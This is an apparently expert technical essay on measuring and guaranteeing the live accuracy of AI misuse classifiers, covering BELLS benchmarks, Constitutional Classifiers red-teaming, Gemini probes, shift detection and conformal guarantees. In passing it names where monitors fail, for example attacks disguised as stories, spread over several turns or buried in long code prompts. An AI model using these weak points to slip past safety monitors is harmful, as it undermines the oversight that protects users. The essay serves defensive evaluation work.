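Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) describe BELLS, the predecessor of BELLS-O, in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. BELLS contains 990 plainly worded prompts, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 jailbreak versions. In early 2025, the researchers used BELLS to compare commercial and open-source misuse classifiers with general language models asked only whether a prompt was harmful.

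One of the classifiers, LLM Guard, caught about 80% of the harmful jailbreaks. (The summary table appears to have the jailbreak and plain-prompt columns swapped, judging by the results for each category of harm.) It caught none of the plainly worded harmful requests in nine of the 11 categories, including weapons of mass destruction and hacking. It also flagged none of the plain harmless prompts.

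LLM Guard flagged almost nothing on plain prompts. Its accuracy floor on them would be about 45% if half were harmful, but 94.9% if only one in a thousand were.

LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard specialize in jailbreaks and prompt injections, not in harmful content generally, so their low scores may come from using the wrong tool. In a companion post, *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the BELLS researchers defend testing them anyway on the grounds that a deployed filter has to deal with every kind of threat. That is a fair point about deployment, and for an operator the effect on β is the same whatever the reason for the low scores.

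Specialized classifiers can also make the opposite mistake of flagging harmless prompts. On the jailbreak datasets in BELLS-O, the commercial classifier Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless requests written in the form of a jailbreak. On the prompt-injection datasets, it had a similar recall of 95.6% but a false-positive rate of only 14.4%. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, its floor would be about 52% on the jailbreak data and 86% on the prompt-injection data. Few ordinary users phrase their requests as jailbreaks, so its false-positive rate on live traffic could be far lower than on either kind of dataset.

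Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that general language models detected misuse better than specialized classifiers. A year later, Waibl and colleagues found no significant difference between the best of each at detecting ordinary harmful content, although general models still did better on jailbreaks. A benchmark result can therefore go out of date as classifiers change, even if the prompts stay the same.

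### When the underlying model changes

Some misuse classifiers, like Fomin's probe, use the activations of the language model they protect as input instead of text. When a developer upgrades that model, the same conversation produces different activations, but the classifier still applies the weights it learned from the old ones. Its verdicts can change even though the conversations and their correct labels haven't. The accuracy figure was measured on a combination of model and classifier that is no longer in use.

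Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, simulated this problem. They trained a simple classifier to detect toxic comments on news sites, using embeddings from small Qwen models. They then left the classifier alone and added random noise to the embeddings of the test comments. AUC fell from between 85% and 90% to about 50%, which is no better than chance. Accuracy fell to 51.7% on a set that was half toxic, for a floor of 46.7%. (If the scores in each class follow bell curves of equal width, the starting AUC corresponds to an accuracy of about 77% to 82%, and so to a floor of 72% to 77%.)

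The classifier's average confidence fell much less, from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had confidence above 0.8. A review queue of the least confident verdicts would therefore have missed most of the errors. The lower confidence would probably have increased the share of empty sets, which might have alerted an operator who hadn't yet recalibrated.

The simulated changes were probably not small. Sahoo and colleagues say that noise of size 0.02 turns an embedding by about one degree. But in their formula for random noise, 0.02 is the standard deviation in every dimension, and some of the embeddings have 896 dimensions. For those embeddings, the noise would be about 0.02 × √896 = 0.6 times as long as the embedding and would turn it by about 31 degrees. They also caution that real model updates may behave differently from their simulation. The experiment shows that a classifier can fail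 while remaining confident, but not that a routine upgrade would cause this.

As with an update to the classifier itself, an operator can check for this problem by rerunning the old benchmark, without any live labels.

### From test sets to live traffic

These experiments all compare one collection of prompts with another. They are good evidence that measured accuracy depends on the prompts used. Qwen3Guard's floor, for example, was 29%, 86% or 91%, depending on the test. But an operator can't use them to predict how much accuracy will fall on live traffic, or whether it will fall at all. Fomin similarly notes that leave-one-dataset-out tests may be too pessimistic or too optimistic if the datasets don't resemble production traffic.

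When misuse is rare, missed harmful prompts hardly affect the live error rate, and Qwen3Guard lost accuracy in Young's test mainly through such misses. By contrast, a rise in the false-positive rate from 0.4% to 17.4%, the range Fomin found on harmless text, would raise the live error rate by about 17 points. The most striking results in this literature are therefore often the least relevant to average coverage, although they matter greatly for catching misuse.

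Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, come closer to live traffic. They trained a detector for self-harm content on Reddit posts, using posts from a forum about suicide as positive examples and posts from a forum for teenagers as negative ones. They then tested it on 20,000 labeled items from an internal log of people's exchanges with language models:

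| | Reddit posts | Chat logs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.15% | 99.35% |
| Recall | 96.0% | 36.0% |
| False-positive rate | 1.8% | 0.4% |
| Precision | 98.1% | 30.2% |
| Coverage floor | 92.15% | 94.35% |

Accuracy rose, along with the coverage floor, although Zhang and Ren describe this as a significant drop in accuracy. An operator who had claimed a floor of 92.15% based on the Reddit test would have been right.

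We can calculate the counts from the percentages. The logs contained 89 self-harm items. The detector flagged 32 of them, missed 57, and raised 74 false alarms, for a total of 131 errors. A detector that never flagged anything would have made only 89 errors, so the coverage guarantee would have been stronger without the detector.

Even these logs aren't a random sample of traffic. Five people labeled each item, and Zhang and Ren kept only the items on which all five agreed. This probably removed many of the hard cases, so accuracy on the complete logs may well be lower. The labels also meant different things in the two tests. Reddit posts were labeled by the forum they came from, while annotators labeled the log items by what they said.

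To find out why recall had dropped, Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the Reddit test posts. Accuracy fell to 84.2% and recall to 69.9%, while the false-positive rate hardly changed. The floor fell from 92.15% to 79.2%. They argue that the paraphrases kept the original meaning, because more than 98% of them scored above 0.8 for semantic similarity. But one of their published examples leaves out most of what the writer said about feeling alone, so some of the new errors may be reasonable classifications of a changed text.

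They also retrained the detector, adding some of its false alarms from the logs as a third class of training data. Recall on the log benchmark rose from 36% to 93% and precision from 30% to 82%, which makes the detector far more useful. Accuracy rose by only half a percentage point, to 99.88%, so the coverage floor is barely higher.

### What developers measure on their own traffic

AI companies can run a classifier on real conversations, but like any other operator, they lack labels for them. They can most easily measure the flag rate, the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. This rate includes both correct and false flags, so it is neither an error rate nor a false-positive rate.

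Anthropic has published flag rates for several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which look for attempts to get dangerous information such as help with chemical or biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a test on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% for a newer version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025. This was a shadow deployment, meaning the classifier gave verdicts on live traffic without acting on them.

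The same paper includes a rare comparison between a public dataset and live traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot requests. On Anthropic's production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The refusal rate on WildChat was therefore 1.4 to 2.6 times the live rate. This relative difference is large, but it would change the coverage floor by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

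A low flag rate does limit the average error rate. False flags can't exceed all flags, and missed misuse can't exceed all misuse, so

live error rate ≤ flag rate + π

If at most 0.1% of the traffic were the kind of misuse the classifier is meant to detect, the newer system's error rate would be at most 0.15%, and coverage would be at least 94.85%. This would hold even if the classifier caught none of that misuse.

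Anthropic tests how well the classifiers catch misuse by paying people to attack them. The newer system faced about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours. Cunningham and colleagues counted one "high-risk vulnerability", their term for an attack that gets reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. That is 0.005 per thousand attempts. The rate is useful for comparing systems under similar attack, but it isn't a miss rate. A single success may come after thousands of failed variations on one idea, and attempts that get only a few answers don't count.

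They also tested versions of the classifiers on about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier attacks, all by people whose exchanges were not used for training. The best version of a probe that reads Claude's activations let through about 1.4% of the attacks. This is closer to a miss rate, but it was measured on paid attackers rather than on the people who misuse Claude in practice.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They measured false-positive rates partly on user traffic from which Google had removed personal information. They assumed this traffic was harmless, so any real attack the probe caught there would count as a false positive. They measured miss rates separately, on attacks that experts wrote or language models generated.

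The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments flagged 0.7% of short, ordinary coding prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised as stories. They report a "test error" of 2.64% for this probe, which is a weighted average and not the theorem's β. It counts false positives on ordinary traffic ten times as much as misses, because they want the probe to flag almost no ordinary users.

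Context length made the largest difference. One of Kramár and colleagues' older probe designs missed 10% of short attacks but 88% of attacks buried in very long prompts that were mostly computer code. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts, its accuracy floor would have fallen from about 90% on short prompts to 51% on long ones. They reduced the misses on long prompts to 3% with a new design trained only on shorter prompts, and to 1.3% by training the older design on long ones at 22 times the cost. They could fix this weakness because they had thought to build a labeled test for it.

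Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. But the published miss rates, like Anthropic's, come from attacks that somebody collected or created. To measure recall on live traffic, a developer would have to find the misuse the classifier missed. At a flag rate of 0.05%, that means searching the other 99.95% of conversations.

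## Estimating live accuracy without labels

Estimating the live error rate from unlabeled conversations would help a developer who can't search all the unflagged traffic for missed misuse, but no method can always do it. A small example shows why.

Suppose a service receives 100,000 conversations. Of these, 100 are misuse of a familiar kind, and the classifier flags 90 of them. Another 2,000 form a new cluster, full of slang that neither the benchmark nor the classifier's training data contains, and the classifier flags none of them. The other 97,900 are ordinary harmless conversations, of which the classifier wrongly flags 5%. The slang might come from a video game or from drug dealing:

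| | Cluster is harmless | Cluster is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations flagged | 4,985 | 4,985 |
| Errors | 4,905 | 6,905 |
| Accuracy | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| Recall | 90% | 4.3% |
| Coverage floor with α = 0.05 | 90.1% | 88.1% |

The conversations are the same in both columns, so the classifier's scores, flags, empty sets and every other statistic of the unlabeled traffic are the same too. An accuracy estimate based on them must be the same in both cases, so it will be wrong in at least one. An annotator who knows the slang could determine which case holds by reading a few dozen conversations, but that means paying for labels.

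### Why no method works in general

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general version of this result. They assume exact knowledge of the benchmark's distribution of items and labels, and of which inputs arrive in live traffic. Even then, an arbitrary classifier's live accuracy can be calculated only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about how live traffic differs from the benchmark, leaves just one possible rule for labeling live items.

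The proof takes two labeling rules that both fit the data and constructs a classifier that, wherever the rules differ, picks the label that is more likely under the second rule than under the first. This classifier has a higher error rate under the first rule, but nothing in the data shows which rule is true.

The proof uses a classifier chosen to suit the two rules, so it doesn't show that every classifier's accuracy is unknowable. For example, if exactly 1,000 of the slang conversations were harmful, accuracy would be 94.1% whichever 1,000 they were, though the operator would still need to know how many were harmful.

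Garg and colleagues also show that covariate shift and label shift can both explain the same data yet imply different error rates. To put numbers on their example, suppose a classifier's only input is one number per conversation. On the benchmark, half the conversations are harmless, with numbers that follow a bell curve centered on 0, and half are harmful, with numbers that follow a bell curve centered on 2. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1. In live traffic, the distribution of the numbers matches a mixture of 90% of the first curve and 10% of the second.

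Under label shift, 10% of live conversations are harmful. Conversations at 1, where the curves cross, were harmful half the time on the benchmark but are harmful only 10% of the time in live traffic. Under covariate shift, they are still harmful half the time, and about 28% of all live conversations are harmful. If the classifier flags everything above 2, its live accuracy is 93% under label shift and 78% under covariate shift. No method that estimates accuracy without labels can get both figures right.

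Garg and colleagues state that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but they missed some exceptions because of a sign error in their derivation. For example, if the classifier flags everything above 1, its accuracy is 84% under both assumptions. Their conclusion that no single method can handle both kinds of shift still holds, because at other cutoffs the two assumptions give different accuracies.

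Han and colleagues prove a related result for prediction sets. They construct two live distributions with identical inputs, in which one group of items belongs to a certain class in the second distribution but not in the first. A method that covers every class in both cases without using live labels must include that class for much of the group. If the first distribution is the true one, including the class makes the sets larger on average than they need to be.

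In the slang example, suppose the operator wants 90% coverage among harmful conversations whether or not the cluster is harmful. If it is harmful, there are 2,100 harmful conversations, and the sets must include "harmful" for at least 1,890 of them, of which at least 1,790 are in the cluster. An operator who reviews every conversation whose set includes "harmful" would read at least 1,790 conversations about what may be a video game, and would have to do the same for any other unfamiliar cluster that might be harmful.

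### What an assumption adds

These results don't rule out methods that assume something about how traffic differs from the benchmark. Under covariate shift, each kind of conversation keeps its benchmark error rate, so the operator can weight the benchmark's errors by how common each kind is in live traffic relative to the benchmark. In the earlier example with chats and stories, this gives the correct live error rate of 11%. The method can't estimate the classifier's error rate on the slang cluster, because the benchmark contains no such conversations.

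Under label shift, recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, so the operator can use the earlier formula to estimate the prevalence of misuse from the share of traffic flagged. In the slang example, the classifier flags 4.985% of traffic. With benchmark rates of 90% for recall and 5% for false positives, the estimate is (4.985 − 5) / (90 − 5), or about −0.02%. If the cluster is harmless, the true prevalence is 0.1%, and the estimate is negative only because the live false-positive rate is 4.9% instead of 5%. The estimate is the same if the cluster is harmful, although the true prevalence is then 2.1%.

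Although prevalence can't be negative, an estimate this close to zero doesn't prove that the label-shift assumption is false. With 100,000 conversations, chance variation in the share flagged gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.08 percentage points. The benchmark adds much more uncertainty. If it has 500 harmless items, the false-positive rate has a standard error of about 1 point, so the error in estimating a prevalence of 0.1% is more than 1 point. Reducing the benchmark's contribution to that error to 0.02 points would require more than a million harmless items.

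The accuracy estimate is less affected. An operator who replaces the negative prevalence estimate with zero estimates accuracy at 95.0%, which is almost exactly right if the cluster is harmless and about two percentage points too high if it is harmful.

### Counting low-confidence verdicts

Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues propose, relies on the idea that classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong. It works as follows:

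1. Run the classifier on labeled benchmark items that it didn't train on, and record its error rate and its confidence in each verdict.
2. Find the confidence level t at which the share of benchmark items below t equals the error rate.
3. Count the share of live items below t. This share is the estimated live error rate.

If the classifier was wrong about 50 of 1,000 benchmark items, the threshold t is just above the 50th lowest benchmark confidence, say 0.62. If 8% of live verdicts have confidence below 0.62, the estimated live error rate is 8%.

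The 50 least confident verdicts are not necessarily the 50 wrong ones, because some confident verdicts are wrong and some unconfident ones are right. These two groups are the same size on the benchmark by construction, but the estimate is correct on live traffic only if they are also the same size there. If the slang conversations are harmful and the classifier is confident that they aren't, the confident errors will outnumber the unconfident correct verdicts, and the estimated error rate will be too low.

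For a yes-or-no flag with a cutoff of 0.5, this method amounts to counting empty sets. If an operator sets the threshold on the benchmark's predicted labels, with α equal to the benchmark error rate, the share of live conversations with empty sets equals the method's estimate, apart from rounding. The method therefore has the weakness described earlier, that confident mistakes don't produce empty sets.

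On many image datasets, the method's estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracy. They were worse when the test images contained new subtypes of familiar classes, such as dog breeds missing from the training data, which are a fair analogy for new kinds of misuse. On four datasets of this kind, the better version of the method had an average error of 7 to 18 points, compared with 4 to 10 points when the subtypes were familiar.

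Garg and colleagues also tested their method on a toxicity classifier, using online comments that mentioned particular groups, such as women, Muslims or Black people. The method's accuracy estimates were off by about 7 points on average, compared with 11 to 17 points for the other methods they tried. That is still larger than the 5% error rate in the running example.

### Searching for the worst plausible labels

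A coverage guarantee needs an upper limit on the error rate, and an estimate that is accurate on average doesn't provide one. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, try to compute such a limit from unlabeled data. They train a second classifier, called a critic, to agree with the classifier being evaluated on the benchmark and disagree with it as often as possible on live traffic. The critic represents a labeling rule that matches most of the classifier's correct benchmark predictions but gives it as many errors as possible on live traffic.

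The disagreement discrepancy is the share of live items on which the two classifiers disagree, minus the same share on the benchmark. With n benchmark items and m live ones, the bound says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

live error rate ≤ benchmark error rate + disagreement discrepancy + √((n + 4m) log(1/δ) / (2nm))

The true labels also come from some rule, and a classifier's error rate is how often it disagrees with that rule. The rise in the error rate from benchmark to live traffic is therefore the true rule's disagreement discrepancy. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large, adding it to the benchmark error rate gives a valid upper limit on the live error rate. The last term allows for sampling error.

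Suppose a critic can pick out the slang cluster, labels all of it harmful, and agrees with the classifier everywhere else. Its discrepancy is 2 points, so with a benchmark error rate of 5%, the first two terms add up to 7%, just above the classifier's error rate of 6.9% if the cluster is harmful. But with 1,000 benchmark items, 100,000 live ones and δ = 0.01, the last term adds 9.6 points, raising the limit to 16.6%. With α = 0.05, the coverage floor is then about 78%. A benchmark of 100,000 items would reduce the last term to about 1.1 points.

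The bound assumes that the true labels' discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. Nobody can check this assumption without live labels, and Rosenfeld and Garg point out that, apart from sampling error, it is equivalent to the bound itself. They argue that the assumption is reasonable because true labels usually follow fairly simple rules and nobody chooses them to make the classifier look bad.

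The second argument is weaker for misuse because some users do look for requests that the classifier gets wrong. They may be too few to affect the average much, but their conversations are the ones the operator most wants to catch.

The choice of critic involves a trade-off. A critic flexible enough to recognize live traffic could simply reverse the classifier's verdict on all of it, and the limit would be useless. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore restrict critics to linear functions of the classifier's internal features or of its outputs. They tested both on 11 image benchmarks. The table leaves out classifiers whose training deliberately made the benchmark and live data hard to tell apart:

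| Method | True error was no higher than predicted | Average distance from true error |
|---|---|---|
| Critic using internal features | 100% | 28.1 points |
| Critic using outputs | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 30.0% | 6.7 points |

Average thresholded confidence was much closer to the true error rate on average, but it underestimated that rate 70% of the time, so an operator who used it as β would usually have claimed too high a coverage floor. The limit from the critic using internal features always held but was very pessimistic. For the classifiers that the table leaves out, the limit from the critic using outputs held only 75% of the time, because the way those classifiers were trained keeps the critic's discrepancy small whether or not the true error rate is small.

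For a misuse flag, the outputs are little more than one score, so a critic given only the outputs can do little except move the cutoff. It couldn't separate the slang cluster from other harmless conversations with similar scores. An operator would probably need the more pessimistic version. None of these experiments used text.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the way the critic is trained could make the limit on the error rate too low. Standard training can't optimize a count of disagreements, because the count isn't a smooth function, so researchers optimize a smooth substitute. Marchant and colleagues prove that, for the substitutes in use, even a perfectly optimized critic may not have the largest possible discrepancy. They propose a substitute without this flaw, which gave a larger discrepancy in almost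 80% of the cases they tested.

This flaw probably doesn't affect a yes-or-no flag. With two labels, Rosenfeld and Garg's substitute becomes the logistic loss with the label reversed. If the benchmark and live terms have equal weight, the best critic disagrees with the classifier on exactly the inputs that are more common in live traffic than on the benchmark, which also maximizes the true discrepancy. However, this result assumes a critic with unlimited flexibility, and the critics used in practice are linear.

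A more recent approach uses knowledge from outside both the benchmark and the traffic. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the classifier's predictions with those of a large general-purpose image model, then estimates accuracy from how closely the classifier agrees with the combination. The estimates had an average error of 6.53 points, compared with 6.72 for the next-best method. The error rose to 7.32 with a different general-purpose model.

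These gains are small, but an outside model could in principle distinguish the two slang cases if it had learned the slang. The operator would then have to estimate the outside model's accuracy on live traffic, which is the same problem they already have with the classifier.

### Alarms when scores change

Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested whether a change in a misuse classifier's scores can serve as an alarm when there are no labels. The experiments used two small text classifiers and two larger models, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma.

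In each run, a classifier scored 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a new collection. The collections included paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks from public databases, and harmful prompts with suffixes optimized by computer to fool a classifier. The monitor measured the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the first 100 or 200 scores and the latest 100 or 200, and raised an alarm when the gap exceeded a level that had been rare in runs without a change.

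Leong counted a success if the alarm came after the change and a matching run without a change stayed quiet. This happened in 694 of 800 runs, or 86.8%. All 800 runs with a change eventually produced an alarm, but in the other 106, the alarm came before the change, the matching run also produced one, or both. With the shorter window, successful alarms came an average of about 40 prompts after the change.

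As Leong acknowledges, the test measures changes in scores, not losses of accuracy. The traffic switched from entirely harmless to mostly harmful, so even a classifier that caught every harmful prompt would have triggered the alarm. A clear example is a collection of 300 long texts with harmful passages hidden in them. The software passed only the first 1,000 characters of each text to the classifiers, so they saw only harmless material in 200 of the texts, but the alarms still went off.

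Varied harmless traffic can also set off the monitor. When Leong ran a mix of harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code, creative writing and longer conversations, through one of the small classifiers, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. An operator can reduce these false alarms by using representative traffic to set the alarm threshold.

In the slang example, the monitor might well raise an alarm when the cluster first arrives, if the cluster's scores differ from those of ordinary conversations. But it would raise the same alarm whether the slang was about games or drugs.

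### Reweighting after an alarm

Leong also tested whether an operator could respond to an alarm by reweighting the calibration data, as in the weighted conformal method for covariate shift. A simple model learned to tell calibration prompts from new ones using each classifier's embeddings, and its outputs determined the weights. Leong limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10. The coverage target was 90%, and these are the results for paraphrased prompts:

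| Classifier | Coverage before the change | After the change | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (small) | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation (small) | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

Reweighting had almost no effect for three of the four classifiers. Their embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, enough for the simple model to separate the calibration prompts from the new traffic perfectly. It classified every calibration prompt as unlike the new traffic, so all 300 got the minimum weight of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, the result was the same as with no weights, apart from a small effect of how the method treats the new item.

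Checking the effective sample size, a common diagnostic, would not have revealed this. A low value usually indicates a problem, but here the effective sample size was at its maximum of 300 because all the weights were equal.

Perfect separation doesn't prove that the two sets of prompts differ, either. When Leong split one set of harmless prompts at random and tried to tell the halves apart, the model for Text-Moderation was right on 94% of its training prompts but no better than chance on others. About 30% of the weights still fell to the minimum, although both halves came from the same set. An operator can detect this kind of overfitting by testing the model on prompts it didn't train on.

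Reducing the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most raised coverage on the public jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 directions, the weights for ShieldGemma collapsed again, and with 128 they collapsed for both classifiers. Leong didn't measure coverage with the reduced embeddings on the paraphrased prompts, where the losses had been much larger.

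The experiment's design makes all these coverage figures hard to interpret. Every calibration prompt was harmless and Leong treated every new prompt as harmful, so the "before" column shows coverage among harmless prompts and the other two show coverage among harmful ones. Coverage could therefore drop sharply even if the classifier's performance on each class stayed the same. Some of the labels are also doubtful, because the model that wrote the paraphrases sometimes refused, and its refusals stayed in the collection as harmful prompts.

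For the same reason, the recovered coverage is weak evidence that reweighting works. Reweighting can only set the threshold from the scores of harmless prompts, which don't show how harmful prompts score. A higher threshold would raise coverage anyway, because it puts more labels into the sets, and Leong didn't measure how large the sets became. For DeBERTa on the public jailbreaks, reweighting raised coverage from 82.5% to 98.5%, far above the target, which suggests that many sets may have contained both labels. The collapse of the weights is a firmer result because it depends only on the embeddings, not the labels.

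### Estimating whether each verdict is wrong

Sandoval and Topcu go beyond a classifier's score by training probes on its internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict is wrong under the operator's policy. They use a separate probe for each type of verdict because a wrong "safe" verdict misses misuse, while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless.

The probes can detect some of the classifier's confident errors. On one dataset, they identified 35% of the unsafe items that Llama Guard 3 had passed, compared with 10% for probes given only its confidence score. Training the probes required thousands of labeled examples of the operator's policy.

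Averaging the probes' estimates over all traffic gives an estimated error rate. Sandoval and Topcu prove that this rate is correct on average if the probes are calibrated to current traffic, meaning that verdicts with an estimated 10% chance of being wrong are wrong 10% of the time. But only live labels can confirm the calibration, and it may fail when traffic changes. The classifier's internal state is the same whether the slang cluster is harmful or harmless, so the probes would give the same estimate in both cases.

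Sandoval and Topcu use the probes to reverse verdicts that are probably wrong and to detect changes in traffic. Their monitor counts verdicts that look doubtful and raises an alarm when the count shows a sustained increase. To test it, they withheld ten categories of harm from the probes' training, then added each category to a stream of ordinary test items in ten separate runs. In each run, the withheld category's share of the stream rose steadily from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, at a median share of 11.5%. It also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without any change.

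A simple comparison of score distributions, similar to Leong's, also detected all 100 changes. It took slightly longer, with a median share of 13.4%, but raised no false alarms. Average thresholded confidence raised an alarm in all 90 unchanged runs under the same settings, and in 8 under a stricter setting. The share of low-confidence verdicts had drifted from 6.1% during calibration to 7.3% afterwards, although Sandoval and Topcu hadn't added any attacks. That drift would change an accuracy estimate by little more than a point, but it was enough to keep the alarm on.

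A share of 11.5% is over a hundred times the 0.1% prevalence in the running example. Even the category that the monitor caught earliest had reached a median share of 6.3% by then, about three times that of the slang cluster. A steady 2% might still trigger an alarm eventually, because the test accumulates evidence over time. The experiment didn't test this, since the added share rose past 2% within the first 1,300 items, and all of its changes were simulated.

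Sandoval and Topcu acknowledge that accuracy can change without changing the counts their monitor tracks. They also ran several attack campaigns in sequence, updating the probes after each alarm and resetting the monitor to treat the previous attacks as normal traffic. Two later campaigns, one of them involving fraud, raised no alarm, although attacks in both categories had always triggered one when added to clean traffic. Because the operator buys labels only after an alarm, nobody would have checked whether those campaigns had lowered the classifier's accuracy.

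## What a labeled sample of live traffic can guarantee

An operator who can't learn β from unlabeled traffic can pay people to label a sample of it. The strength of the resulting guarantee depends on how the operator picks the conversations, how much misuse the sample contains, and whether the labels are correct.

### An upper limit on the error rate

Suppose the operator draws conversations at random from one day's million and reviewers label them under the current policy. The share that the classifier got wrong is an estimate of that day's β. For the estimate to fall within a margin h of the true rate in 95% of samples, the operator needs about

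n = 1.96² × β(1 − β) / h²

labels. If β is 5% and the margin is one percentage point, that is 1,825 labels. A margin of two points takes about 460, and half a point takes about 7,300. The volume of traffic hardly matters, so a service with a billion conversations a day would need the same 1,825.

A guarantee needs an upper limit on β, and the usual choice is the exact binomial limit that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. The 95% version of this limit is at or above the true error rate in at least 95% of random samples. If β_U is the limit and δ is the chance that it is too low, then by the theorem, coverage is at least 1 − α − β_U with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of labeled sample.

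The table applies this with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05 to samples in which the classifier was wrong about 5% of the conversations:

| Random live labels | Errors found | Upper limit on β | Coverage floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 10.2% | 84.8% |
| 500 | 25 | 6.9% | 88.1% |
| 1,825 | 91 | 5.9% | 89.1% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 5.4% | 89.6% |

δ is a different kind of failure from α and β. Those two count conversations whose sets miss the true label, while δ is the chance of drawing such a lucky sample that the stated floor is false. An operator who wants to keep the original 90% claim can do so with 1,825 labels by lowering α to 0.04, which gives a floor of 90.1%.

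The limit applies only to the traffic the operator sampled from. Labels from Monday don't guarantee anything about Friday, but 260 random labels a day for a week would give a limit on the average error rate for that week. The operator also has to fix the number of labels in advance. Someone who recalculates the limit after every hundred labels and stops when it is low enough will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) describes a test that allows this kind of repeated checking and also uses unlabeled data, but it requires an assumption about how the traffic changes, such as pure label shift.

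### Calibrating on the same labels

Once the operator has 1,825 labeled live conversations, ordinary split conformal prediction becomes possible, and it has no β to subtract. At α = 0.05, the threshold is the 1,735th smallest of the 1,825 scores, and coverage is at least 95% on average over possible samples. To have 95% confidence in the one sample that the operator actually drew, the threshold has to be a little higher, at the 1,750th score. The same labels therefore support three different claims, all with 95% confidence:

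| Use of the 1,825 labels | Guaranteed coverage |
|---|---|
| Estimate β, then calibrate on predicted labels with α = 0.05 | 89.1% |
| Estimate β, then return the plain verdict | 94.1% |
| Calibrate on the true labels | 95%, or any other target up to about 99.8% |

(The first row assumes enough unlabeled calibration data for its own random variation to be negligible.)

The drawback of the higher targets is that more of the uncertain conversations get both labels. But the operator can at least use the sets with both labels to identify which conversations need a reviewer, and calibration on predicted labels can't produce such sets for a yes-or-no flag.

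In Flechsig and Pilz's height-and-weight example, too, calibrating directly on the 1,000 true labels used to compute the accuracy figure gave higher coverage than calibrating on the predicted labels.

The accuracy-based method makes sense when data protection rules prevent anyone from keeping or sharing the labels. For example, a hospital might release a classifier and its accuracy but no patient records. Even then, whoever holds the labels could compute the conformal threshold before deleting them and share only that number, which reveals about as little as an accuracy figure. The method is therefore mainly useful when the labels are already gone or inaccessible and nobody computed a threshold while they were available.

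### A guarantee for harmful conversations

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a random sample of 1,825 conversations contains about two harmful ones. The sample can support a claim about average coverage but provides almost no evidence about misuse.

Han and colleagues give a procedure for guaranteeing coverage within each class, which they call a target audit. It uses labeled items from live traffic and works as follows for K classes:

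1. Take the m labeled items of one class and sort their nonconformity scores.
2. Allow this class a failure probability of δ / 2K.
3. If (1 − α)^m is greater than δ / 2K, there are too few items. Set the threshold to infinity, so that every prediction set includes this label.
4. Otherwise, find the smallest k for which a binomial count with m trials and success probability 1 − α reaches k with probability at most δ / 2K. The k-th smallest score is the threshold.

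With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage is then at least 1 − α in every class at once. The guarantee doesn't depend on how live traffic differs from the benchmark, because it doesn't use the benchmark.

Step 3 determines the minimum number of examples. With two classes, α = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, each class may fail with probability 0.05 / 4 = 1.25%. Each class therefore needs at least 86 examples, because 86 is the smallest m for which 0.95^m is at most 1.25%. With exactly 86 harmful conversations, the threshold is the highest of their scores. It is too low only if all 86 came from the best-fitting 95% of harmful conversations, which has a probability of 0.95^86, or about 1.2%.

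The factor of 2 in δ / 2K reserves half of the failure probability for a second result, a limit on how far the thresholds can be above the ideal ones. An operator who cares only about minimum coverage for harmful conversations can use the full 5% for that guarantee and needs 59 examples.

Finding these examples by random sampling requires many labels. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it takes 86,000 labels on average to find 86 harmful conversations, which is more than 1,400 hours of work at one minute each. About half of samples that size would contain fewer than 86, so the operator would need about 102,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding enough. Han and colleagues' general formula for random streams gives 198,000, which is sufficient but more than necessary because the formula uses simpler, more cautious bounds.

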